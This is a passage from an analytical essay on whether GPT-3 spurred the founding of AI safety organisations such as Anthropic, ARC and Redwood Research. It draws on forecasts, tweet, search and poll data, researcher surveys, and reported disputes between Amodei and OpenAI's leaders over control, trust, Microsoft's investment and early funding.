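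The team had seven people and planned to hire one or two more. It devoted about 60% of its effort to tasks that are too hard for people to judge unaided. For example, it trained models to summarize more text than a human trainer had time to read, and used weaker models to help people check the results. Another 20% went into applying basic alignment methods to the API, and the rest into conceptual work and experiments with human debates. Christiano admitted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, still thought the team was "pretty doomed", although Yudkowsky had praised one of its recent results as relevant to real alignment problems.

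Christiano was recruiting, so he had an incentive to make the work sound important. His research agenda also predated GPT-3. The model gave him a better system to test it on, gave his employer a business reason to support it, and probably made it easier to explain to applicants.

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy proposed a broader version in March 2021. She called for work on "narrowly superhuman" models, which might already hold more knowledge of a particular subject than the people training them. One of her examples was getting GPT-3 to give the best medical advice it could. GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of medical text, but it learned to continue text plausibly, and that text includes bad advice. The trainers are not doctors, so they can't simply mark each answer right or wrong. A method that worked here might be an early version of what people would need to supervise systems more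 capable than themselves. Open Philanthropy issued a call for proposals later that year, so the idea had some influence on what funders would support.

In November 2021, Jones, who was by then working at Anthropic, wrote a recruitment post. He recalled that a lot of people in AI safety "sat up and noticed" GPT-3 because it might already have some of the problems they expected in more dangerous systems. As a result, he wrote, AI safety had "suddenly developed an empirical subfield". Its experiments needed software with hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code, and few people in the field had the skills to write it. Anthropic was short of engineers, and he had heard the same from several other safety organizations.

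"Suddenly" is an exaggeration, since Christiano's experiments with human feedback began before GPT-3. Jones's statement is compatible with his remark seven months earlier that he knew nobody else who had changed careers. People already in AI safety could switch to experiments on language models without anybody new entering the field. His observation about engineers is more useful, because it suggests that GPT-3 affected what kind of organization people wanted to build. A group that experiments on large models needs programmers, computers and a lot more money than a group doing mathematical research, which can manage with a few theorists.

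### Critics of GPT-3

The day after the GPT-3 paper came out, the blogger nostalgebraist posted a review on LessWrong, "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". He thought GPT-2 had been the real advance because it showed how capable larger Transformers could be when few people knew this. He saw GPT-3 as a larger version of the same thing, and found its test scores underwhelming for a model more than a hundred times as big. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled in 2022 that this view had been the consensus. His own side of the argument had done well by then, so his account of how badly others had misjudged GPT-3 needs some caution. But the review dates from 2020, and it shows that an informed reader could accept every result in the paper and learn almost nothing new about scaling.

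In August 2020, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, concluded that GPT-3 wrote fluently but had no reliable understanding of the world. OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so a colleague ran their tests, which described everyday situations for GPT-3 to continue. In one, a thirsty person absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the person was dead.

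Gwern replied to tests of this kind that sampling a model's output can prove that it has some knowledge but not that it lacks it, because a different prompt might bring it out. This is a fair point about GPT-3's knowledge but a weaker defense of GPT-3 as a product, since a customer needs the right answer without trying a dozen prompts. The point also applies to the enthusiasts' evidence, because a hand-picked parody shows only that GPT-3 could sometimes write well.

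Marcus and Davis disagreed with Gwern mainly about what GPT-3's failures implied for larger models. Marcus and Davis thought the failures came from the method itself and that scale would not fix them. Gwern thought GPT-3 was much better than such a crude model, trained in almost the simplest way possible, should have been, and that its remaining errors would shrink with scale, as its predecessors' had. Tests on GPT-3 alone could not settle this, because both sides agreed about most of what it got wrong.

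### Formal forecasts

Formal forecasts were more precise than the forum posts, though not much more useful for isolating GPT-3's effect. In late 2020, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used the scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper to project how larger models would do on the same tests. GPT-3 performed about as well as the trend in the smaller models implied, so a forecaster who had already seen those seven models would have had little reason to revise an estimate when GPT-3 arrived. But nobody outside OpenAI had seen them before the public learned about all eight on the same day.

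In September 2020, Cotra published a draft report on "biological anchors", the most detailed forecast of the period. She estimated when someone could train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first used biological reference points to estimate how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods. At the low end, a human brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years or so. At the high end, all the nervous systems in evolutionary history may have performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which assumed that the network would be about as powerful as a brain and would need as much training data as machine learning results suggested. She then estimated how quickly algorithms would improve and computing would get cheaper, and how much developers would be willing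 to spend. Her median estimate for when a developer could afford the training was around 2050.

GPT-3's training used about a third as much compute as the lowest of these reference points, but Cotra gave little weight to the possibility that so little would be enough. She had known about the scaling work early, yet her median was three decades away, compared with one decade for the LessWrong commenter, so people could take scaling seriously without thinking that powerful AI was imminent. Her report gave a single estimate, made after GPT-3, so it can't show how much the model changed her forecast.

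Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts and records how they change over time, had two prominent questions about general AI, but neither clearly shows how GPT-3 changed forecasters' views. The more demanding question opened in August 2020, three months after the GPT-3 paper, so it has no earlier forecasts for comparison. The easier one, about "weakly general" AI, opened in January 2020. Its early history covers both the scaling laws paper and GPT-3, but the people answering it kept changing. It also defined weakly general AI partly by language tests, including a version of the Turing test and a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to. GPT-3 could have brought the forecast date forward by making those tests look easier, without changing anyone's view of when AI might become dangerous.

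Surveys of safety researchers before and after May 2020 would have been much better evidence. The nearest thing is a survey that Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent in spring 2021 to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, 44 of whom replied. He asked two questions about how likely AI was to ruin humanity's long-term prospects, but did not ask when respondents expected powerful AI or whether GPT-3 had changed their minds.

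## How much the public noticed before ChatGPT

Anthropic, Redwood Research and ARC all started before ChatGPT, so they were not a response to the excitement that followed it. They may also have started before any advance in AI capabilities that shocked people outside the field. That depends on how many people knew about GPT-3, and on whether several smaller stories between 2020 and 2022 count as shocks.

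### Who could use GPT-3

The private beta of OpenAI's API opened in June 2020 and was free for its first two months, VentureBeat reported. Customers had to pass a review before releasing a product. In an FAQ updated that September, OpenAI singled out open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, as especially easy to misuse. A general-purpose chatbot fits that description, so OpenAI's rules discouraged the kind of product that later made language models famous.

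By 25 March 2021, more than 300 applications used GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers were building on the API, and the system produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Many of the people who read those words may not have known that GPT-3 had written them. OpenAI's customers included Viable, which used GPT-3 to summarize feedback for companies, and Algolia, which used it to improve search. But GPT-3 had reached some people outside software, as OpenAI said that many of its developers had no traditional background in AI or software engineering.

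When OpenAI removed GPT-3's waiting list on 18 November 2021, it put the number of developers in the tens of thousands. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) reports that ChatGPT had a million users within five days, and *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) cites an estimate of 100 million monthly users in January 2023. By that estimate, ChatGPT had at least a thousand times as many users after two months as GPT-3 had developers after seventeen. This comparison overstates the gap because it leaves out everyone who used GPT-3 through somebody else's app.

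The gap in capability between ChatGPT and earlier models was much smaller than the gap in public attention. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern predicted in 2022 that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, because the launch of ChatGPT panicked them into doing so. He described ChatGPT as a somewhat improved InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions) with a more convenient web interface. OpenAI had offered such models through its API since at least 2021. If Gwern is right, a developer with API access could, at least a year earlier, have seen much of what surprised the public in December 2022. Such a developer could have become alarmed about language models well before the public did, without any special foresight.

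### Posts, searches and news

For *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023), Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues counted English-language tweets that named particular AI tools, from each tool's release to 26 March 2023. They left out retweets and tried to remove bots. The daily averages below are calculated from their totals and dates.

| Tool | Counted from | Tweets | Average per day |
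|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | 237,190 | 230 |
| GitHub Copilot (writes computer code) | 29 October 2021 | 112,315 | 220 |
| Midjourney (makes images) | 21 March 2022 | 350,419 | 950 |
| Stable Diffusion (makes images) | 22 August 2022 | 230,264 | 1,070 |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 1,751,065 | 15,100 |

An average over nearly three years could hide a burst of interest in July 2020, but even if people had posted all the GPT-3 tweets that month, the rate would have been about 7,700 a day, half of ChatGPT's average. The GPT-3 total also includes tweets from after ChatGPT's release, when people had a new reason to mention the older model.

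Miyazaki and colleagues also took a random 10% sample of tweets from May 2020 to April 2023 and counted how many people each week used the hashtags #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence. The number stayed roughly level until around December 2022 and then rose rapidly. Google searches for AI showed the same pattern. The tweet count is probably the best single piece of evidence that GPT-3 caused no public shock, because the sample begins in the month of the GPT-3 paper. Its one important weakness is that many of the tweets before ChatGPT seem to have come from people in the technology business, since their most typical words were ones like "datascience" and "bigdata". Someone who shared a GPT-3 poem with friends would not necessarily have added either hashtag.

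Search data also show how obscure OpenAI was. *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) used Google Trends, which reports relative search volumes, to compare interest in AI with interest in more familiar subjects. Before ChatGPT, Americans usually searched for OpenAI less often than for Blockbuster Video, a retailer that closed in 2014. Searches for OpenAI then rose about fifteenfold, to about the level of Samsung. Searches for AI alignment roughly quadrupled in the two years to February 2023, but were still about as rare as searches for colonizing the moon. Stewart could not tell whether ChatGPT had affected these searches, so some of the growing interest in alignment may have had little to do with public events.

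The best figures on press coverage cover only the end of the period. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected articles about AI from 18 popular free news sites over the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842, a little more than a sixfold increase, though their abstract calls it tenfold. Even sixfold may be slightly too high, because they found the articles through Google, which may favor recent pages. They also describe coverage before ChatGPT as already historically high. Their data begin on 31 May 2022, so they don't measure how much coverage GPT-3 received in 2020.

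Coverage of ChatGPT itself took time to build. It picked up sharply from 4 December, leveled off, and climbed again from 4 January, according to the GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search*. It peaked on 7 and 8 February, around the time Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine, according to a Columbia Journalism Review analysis reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT sparks media frenzy similar to Bitcoin in 2021*. Some of the coverage that looks like a reaction to a new capability was therefore a reaction to large companies competing over it.

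### Opinion polls

Since 2021, Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, has asked Americans how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since, according to Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, which includes a survey from June 2026.

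Pew took the 2022 figure in December of that year, according to an article on the technology site OODA Loop. ChatGPT was already out, but it was a few weeks old at most, and the heaviest coverage was still to come. Pew interviewed its 2023 sample of 11,201 adults between 31 July and 6 August, according to Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023). So the jump in concern came during the first eight months of 2023.

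Public feeling about AI changed little between the 2021 survey and December 2022, even though people saw several image generators and a widely reported claim that a Google chatbot was conscious during that time. Concern rose by one percentage point, which could easily be sampling error, and the share of people who were mainly excited fell from 18% to 15%.

The series starts after GPT-3, so it can't show whether GPT-3 worried anyone in 2020. Because it measures concern, it could also miss people who were astonished by an image generator's output but no more worried about AI in daily life.

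### Machine learning researchers

Most machine learning researchers did not work on AI safety, but they were much better placed than the public to notice GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of their main conferences, in December 2020. If GPT-3 had changed expectations across the profession, surveys of researchers should show it.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated most of the questions from a 2016 survey. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and 738 replied between 12 June and 3 August 2022. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

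| Question | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2059 |
| Median probability that the long-run effect is extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |
| Society should prioritize AI safety research more or much more | 49% | 69% |
| Society should prioritize it much more | 14% | 33% |

The researchers' expected date moved only two years earlier. AI Impacts describes the timeline as eight years shorter because the wait fell from 45 years to 37, but six of those years had passed in the meantime. As a group, the researchers had changed their forecasts far less than the LessWrong users who shortened theirs by decades after trying to make sense of GPT-3.

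Support for safety research grew, and the figures may understate how much, because respondents said whether society should give the work more priority than it had at the time, and the field was larger in 2022 than in 2016. But the survey cannot show whether GPT-3 contributed to this growth. The two measurements were six years apart, and only 17% of the people contacted in 2022 replied, so people who cared about the subject may have been overrepresented.

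A 2019 survey suggests that some expectations about AI's use of language had already changed before GPT-3. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would write a New York Times bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) suggests that recent progress with Transformers might explain the difference. AI Impacts warns that the 2019 survey reworded many questions and that small changes in wording can have large effects, so the 25-year difference is only weak evidence. It is consistent, though, with what some people said about GPT-2, and not GPT-3, having changed their minds.

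### Earlier stories that reached a wider audience

GPT-3 first attracted attention outside AI research in July 2020, when people with early access posted demonstrations. In one of the best known, a developer described a web page in ordinary English and GPT-3 wrote the code for it. Such videos went viral on Twitter, Reddit and Hacker News, according to Flowrite, a company that built a writing tool on GPT-3. On 19 July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained on Twitter that there was far too much hype. The demonstrations were probably a capability shock for programmers and technology investors, but the broader measures of public attention moved little, so Flowrite seems right to have placed the excitement in "tech circles".

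In September 2020, the Guardian published an opinion piece by GPT-3 on why people shouldn't be afraid of AI. It was still the article that AI Business' *GPT-3 milestone marks change of focus for text generation models* mentioned when introducing the model to readers the following year. The Guardian's editors had assembled it from the best parts of eight GPT-3 essays, so readers saw a better piece than the model had written in any one attempt. They also had no easy way to try GPT-3. The article introduced GPT-3 to a much larger audience, but I've found no sign in the Pew, Twitter or search data that it changed what most people thought.

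In June 2021, GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, opened a preview of Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. It ran on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3. Copilot was the first language model tool that many programmers used regularly, but few other people had a reason to use it. Miyazaki and colleagues counted tweets about Copilot only from October 2021, so their total excludes the first reactions.

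In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the Washington Post that LaMDA, an unreleased Google chatbot, was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him. The story received worldwide coverage, but much of the debate was about whether a machine could have feelings and whether Lemoine had fooled himself. Readers could not test LaMDA, and those who believed Google had little reason to revise their view of what AI could do. The story broke the day before AI Impacts began accepting survey responses, which is another reason not to attribute those responses to GPT-3.

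Of the AI systems released before ChatGPT, the image generators are the most likely to have shocked the public. Anyone could judge their results at a glance. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and opened it to many more users in July. Midjourney began an open beta that same month, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion each drew more than four times as many tweets a day as GPT-3, although these averages include the months after ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that coverage of AI-generated images was already growing before ChatGPT. But the number of people using the AI hashtags was still roughly level, so the interest may have been mostly limited to artists, designers and technology enthusiasts.

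### Which organizations came first

The table uses the dates when the organizations announced themselves. Their founders had earlier decided to start them, in Anthropic's case by December 2020.

| Event | Date | New organizations already announced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 demonstrations spread online | July 2020 | None |
| The Guardian publishes its GPT-3 article | September 2020 | None |
| GitHub opens the Copilot preview | June 2021 | ARC and Anthropic |
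| OpenAI announces DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | ARC, Anthropic and Redwood Research |
| The LaMDA story appears | June 2022 | ARC, Anthropic, Redwood Research and some smaller groups |
| Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | ARC, Anthropic, Redwood Research and some smaller groups |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | All of the organizations founded in 2020–2022 |

Anthropic, ARC and Redwood Research were therefore founded before anything that could reasonably be called a shock to the general public. However, they were founded after the July 2020 demonstrations, which would count as a public shock if the public includes programmers and investors who followed technology news. Anthropic's founders, several of whom had built GPT-3, learned nothing new from the demonstrations, but these may have mattered more to the engineers and investors they needed.

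The claim is weakest for the smaller groups that started in 2022, before ChatGPT. Some of their founders, staff and donors decided to get involved while image generators were spreading and newspapers were covering the debate over whether a chatbot had feelings.

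## Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Most of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 or the scaling laws, so we can check roughly when they came to believe in scaling. Their reasons for leaving OpenAI are harder to establish. Dario Amodei, who led the group, has said the group shared a conviction about scaling and safety. Reporters and a former colleague have described years of fighting over who should control OpenAI's research.

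### Who left

Amodei told OpenAI's staff about his departure shortly before the company announced it publicly on 29 December 2020. Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy work, and Chris Olah, who studied what happens inside neural networks, announced their own departures on Twitter. Others left over the next two months with less publicity.

Reports differ on the size of the group that left. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counted Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least nine others. Hagey's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* (Wall Street Journal, March 2026) put the number at nearly a dozen besides the siblings. Fortune (2026) said seven former OpenAI leaders created Anthropic, presumably counting only the founders and not everyone who left with them. The table lists ten members of the group.

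| Person | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3; an author of the scaling laws paper |
| Daniela Amodei | Co-led the early language project; later vice president of safety and policy |
| Tom Brown | First-named author of the GPT-3 paper; an author of the scaling laws paper |
| Ben Mann | Second-named author of the GPT-3 paper |
| Jared Kaplan | First-named author of the scaling laws paper; an author of the GPT-3 paper |
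| Sam McCandlish | Second-named author of the scaling laws paper; an author of the GPT-3 paper |
| Tom Henighan | An author of both papers; first-named author of the October 2020 study of images, video and mathematics |
| Amanda Askell | An author of the GPT-3 paper |
| Jack Clark | Policy director; an author of the GPT-3 paper |
| Chris Olah | Research on the inner workings of neural networks |

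Eight of these ten people co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which had 31 authors, and five co-wrote the scaling laws paper, which had ten. But Alec Radford, who had laid the groundwork for the GPT models, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and an early advocate of scaling, had seen the same results and stayed for years. Knowing about GPT-3 and believing in scaling therefore can't by themselves explain why some people left and others stayed.

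### What the two companies said at the time

The earliest statements were polite. OpenAI wrote in its December notice that Amodei had always shared its goal of responsible AI, and Sam Altman said he looked forward to collaborating for years to come. Amodei told the staff that everyone in the field had to work together because they shared the goal of safe general AI. Neither man gave a reason for the split, and the closest thing to one was the departing group's plan to do less product development and more research.

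OpenAI, meanwhile, was moving toward products. In the same notice, it put Mira Murati, whom it praised for her leadership in launching the API, in charge of research, product and partnerships. She said the company's approach was to use its models to improve products people already used, which would also give it experience with safe deployment. A disagreement about products would fit this timing, but OpenAI had just lost its head of research and would have had to reorganize anyway.

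Anthropic announced itself on 28 May 2021 without mentioning OpenAI (Anthropic, 2021). It named GPT-3 and the scaling laws among its team's earlier research. Amodei said the company would concentrate on research in the immediate term, but it already planned to build "more capable, general, and reliable" systems and then deploy them.

The same day, *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) reported in the Financial Times that the split had followed disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. The article described a tension between research and commercial interests. This explanation was published before Anthropic had a product to sell, so it can't have come from competition for customers.

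### Amodei's explanation

At a conference in July 2023, Amodei explained why he had left OpenAI. Fortune published the transcript that September as *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said that a group within OpenAI had held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues. The first was that more compute would keep making language models better, with almost no end to the improvement. The second was that compute alone would not give a model the right values, so somebody had to work on alignment as well. The group trusted each other, he said, and wanted to work together.

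Amodei dated these beliefs to "the wake of making GPT-2 and GPT-3", which leaves open how much GPT-3 contributed. He was more specific in another conversation published the same month, Amodei and Midha's *Improving AI* (2023). The investor Anjney Midha asked what had made him so confident in scaling when others thought it was crazy, and Amodei named GPT-2, from 2019. Given five examples of English sentences translated into French, the model would try to translate a new one. The result was terrible, perhaps worse than looking up each word in a dictionary. Some people concluded that OpenAI had built a bad translator, but Amodei and his colleagues saw that the model had picked up the pattern from the prompt, and they could think of no reason it would not improve with scale.

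The one thing that surprised him about GPT-3 was that it could write simple Python programs, including some that he thought it could not have copied from existing code. The conventional wisdom was that language models could not reason at all. OpenAI had made no special effort to teach GPT-3 programming, and he estimated that only 0.1% to 1% of the text it collected was Python. He inferred that a larger model trained on much more code would get very good at reasoning.

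Amodei's account is difficult to reconcile with the claim that GPT-3 triggered the founding of Anthropic by changing its founders' beliefs. By his account, GPT-3 strengthened an existing belief and made it more specific. It could still have made the matter feel more urgent, since people may expect a capability for years and act only once it arrives, but he did not say it did.

Amodei was speaking more than two years after he left, and he may have misremembered. He also had an interest in appearing to have been right early, because Anthropic was by then competing for customers and investors. But earlier papers support him on both points. He and four others in the group co-wrote the scaling laws paper, published in January 2020. Amodei and Olah co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on technical safety problems, and Amodei and Brown contributed to a 2017 paper on learning from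 human preferences. Both beliefs were therefore in print before GPT-3 became public. Others in the group may have taken longer to accept scaling, and GPT-3 may have mattered more to them.

Even if Amodei's account is entirely accurate, it explains what the group wanted to work on better than why they had to do it elsewhere. OpenAI had GPT-3, a wealthy partner and, until January 2021, Paul Christiano's team doing alignment experiments on language models. A new company would have to raise a great deal of money just to catch up. People who leave anyway presumably either think their employer will not act on their beliefs or do not trust its leaders.

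### Control, credit and trust

Hagey traced the conflict to several years before GPT-3. She interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders, and reported that personal grievances, as well as concerns about safety, contributed to the split.

In 2017, Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, to list what every employee had contributed. OpenAI then dismissed between 10% and 20% of its 60 employees, in a way Amodei considered needlessly cruel. That autumn, Brockman suggested that OpenAI could sell general AI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and considered quitting.

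Musk left in early 2018. Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman did. Amodei then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei thought the two promises conflicted.

The fight over language models began after Radford's early work on the GPT series. Brockman wanted to join the project, and Dario Amodei, the research director, wanted to keep him off it. Altman lobbied on Brockman's behalf. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman in. At a staff meeting, Dario listed reasons to exclude Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him, which mortified Radford. Altman and Brockman eventually backed down.

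These office politics were probably connected to AI risk, since people who expect larger language models to become extremely powerful have a strong reason to care who controls them. That belief could make a researcher both more worried about safety and more determined to keep a rival away from the project. The participants may not have known how much of their behavior came from principle and how much from dislike.

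Disputes about credit are harder to connect with safety. According to Hagey, Amodei felt that Altman played down his contributions, and he resented Brockman for discussing OpenAI's charter on a podcast when Amodei had done more of the work on it. In 2018, Amodei was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. When Altman promoted Amodei to vice president of research in November 2019, Altman told the board that Amodei would receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever and had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

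A few months later, Altman accused the siblings of plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback. Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, had sat on that board, which may have made the accusation more sensitive. The siblings denied the accusation. Altman said he had heard it from another executive, but when Daniela called that executive into the room, the executive knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having named the executive, and the Amodeis began shouting at him. Altman has said he remembers this somewhat differently, and that he accused them only of "political behavior".

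By March 2020, Altman was asking his executives to write reviews of one another to calm things down. Brockman accused Daniela of creating bureaucratic processes to get her way, and she rebutted him point by point. The GPT-3 paper came out two months later, although people inside OpenAI would have known about the model before the public did. Relationships had already deteriorated badly, and most of the incidents Hagey describes had nothing to do with GPT-3's capabilities.

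Towards the end of 2020, a group formed around Amodei to start a company. Altman went to his house and asked him to stay. Amodei said that if he stayed, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a long memo that contrasted "market" companies, which hope to benefit people by selling them products, with "public-good" companies, which would study AI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal company would be 75% public good and 25% market. The memo supports the view that he objected to the balance between research and business at OpenAI, and also shows that he was willing to do some business himself.

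### Microsoft's investment and the GPT-3 licence

OpenAI needed far more computing power than donations were likely to buy, and Microsoft agreed in July 2019 to invest $1 billion. Microsoft also supplied the cluster of processors OpenAI used to train GPT-3. If the accounts of Amodei's objections are right, the deal also contributed to the founders' departure.

Amodei's main objection concerned a clause in OpenAI's charter that people at the company called merge-and-assist. Under it, OpenAI would stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project came closer to building general AI safely. The clause was meant to prevent a race in which companies neglect safety to finish first. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had seen Amodei's notes, described the dispute in a 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman, which they discussed with Klonick in *Lawfare Daily* (2026).

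The blogger thezvi quotes their account in *OpenAI #16*. During the negotiations, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that allowed Microsoft to block any merger. He concluded that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed." He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed, even after Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he does not remember this. Tech Brew also reported that Microsoft had received the veto.

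If this account is right, Amodei had a serious grievance about safety and about Altman's honesty almost a year before GPT-3. That complaint is more specific than a dislike of commerce, because a company could accept Microsoft's money and still keep the clause if Microsoft agreed.

OpenAI deepened its commercial relationship with Microsoft by licensing GPT-3 to the company three months before Amodei's departure became public. The licence gave Microsoft the right to use the underlying model in its own products, while other customers had only the API. In his two 2023 interviews, Amodei did not mention the licence as a reason for leaving.

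In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei said it was false that he had left because of the Microsoft deal or because he opposed commercialization, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialize GPT-3. He said the disagreement was about how to do these things. This fits the complaint in his memo about the merger clause and the 25% of business. It is harder to reconcile with reports that the investment itself was the central issue.

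GPT-3 may still have contributed to the split by giving OpenAI its first commercial product. Before the API, an argument about the balance between research and business was partly about what OpenAI might become. Afterwards, OpenAI had customers, a new group of staff who served them, and revenue it needed. If this was what finally drove the founders out, GPT-3 helped bring about Anthropic's founding through its effect on OpenAI's business rather than through what people learned from it about AI. The best contemporary evidence for this explanation is the departing group's plan to do less product development.

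### What OpenAI's side has said

The only detailed sworn account of the split comes from Sutskever, who testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. In 2023, he had accused Altman, in a 52-page memo to the company's independent directors, of lying and of setting his executives against one another. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, one of his examples was Amodei's conflict with Brockman and Sutskever himself. Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman had neither accepted nor rejected these conditions.

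Sutskever testified that the conditions seemed unfair to him overall and that Altman should have refused them outright, though he said he did not know precisely what they were. As chief scientist, he would have lost authority if Amodei had taken over all research, and he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified. But he had tried to remove Altman as chief executive, so he was unlikely to be protecting him. Both he and Hagey describe Amodei as seeking more power over research and refusing to work with Brockman, so that part of the account is fairly reliable.

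Other parts of Sutskever's memo were second-hand. For example, Murati had told him that Altman set her against Daniela Amodei, and he had not checked this with the other people involved. He told the lawyers that he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Altman has disputed the general claim that he is dishonest. When Musk's lawyer questioned him at the trial in May 2026, Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", Fortune reported. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but Musk had sued over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business, so the verdict did not settle why Amodei left.

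According to Hagey, Brockman came to see the conflict as partly philosophical. He remembered a debate in early 2016 at the house the Amodeis shared with Karnofsky. Brockman argued that AI developers should tell the whole American public what was coming, while Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be wiser to tell the government first. Brockman took this to mean that they wanted to keep the public uninformed, and years later he thought it showed a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. This interpretation reflects better on OpenAI than the account in which its leaders broke promises about safety.

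Some of the late reports are at least as strong as the early statements. Amodei's notes, his farewell memo and Altman's 2019 email to the board appear to date from the period, even though the public learned about them in 2026. The notes and memo give only Amodei's side, and reporters chose which passages to publish. Hagey does not say who supplied most of the dialogue in her account, and people were recalling conversations from six or more years earlier. The reports of bitter conflict are credible because people on both sides describe it, but the exact words deserve less confidence.

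The accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Amodei and his colleagues believed that scaling would produce very powerful systems, which made it more important that they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to manage them. Both the belief and the distrust predated GPT-3, so the model may have affected when they left, but there is little evidence that it played a larger role.

### The first investors

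The founders wanted a lot of funding from the beginning. Midha recalled that Amodei and Brown called him around the end of 2020, when they were thinking of starting the company, and said they could get by with "like $500". Midha took this to mean $500,000 and said he could probably find it, but Amodei meant $500 million.

Anthropic raised more than that in its first two funding rounds.

| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Other named investors |
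|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt |
| Series B, April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, James McClave, Jaan Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research |

Tallinn and Moskovitz were major donors to AI safety before GPT-3, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research was a nonprofit with ties to effective altruism. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, came from outside this circle. Anthropic's founders had close connections to it, most obviously through Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky.

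The second round depended heavily on FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Bankman-Fried ran. Ellison headed Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, and Singh was a senior engineer at FTX, so three of the six investors Anthropic named came from his companies. Bankman-Fried was also one of effective altruism's most prominent donors, but he bought a stake in Anthropic rather than giving it a grant. FTX went bankrupt seven months after the round.

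Anthropic's first funding round alone was about three times 80,000 Hours' estimate of worldwide spending on AI safety in 2019. However, the comparison exaggerates the growth in safety research, because the investors received shares and Anthropic used much of its money to build large models.

GPT-3 probably made this money easier to raise. The founders could say they had built the most powerful language model to date, and investors could see that a larger model had gained new abilities. This is an inference, since none of the investors gave it as a reason in Anthropic's announcements, but it is more plausible than the idea that GPT-3 persuaded the founders to leave. Without GPT-3, Tallinn and Moskovitz might still have backed a smaller safety group led by the same people, but probably not one that needed hundreds of millions of dollars.

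### The first research

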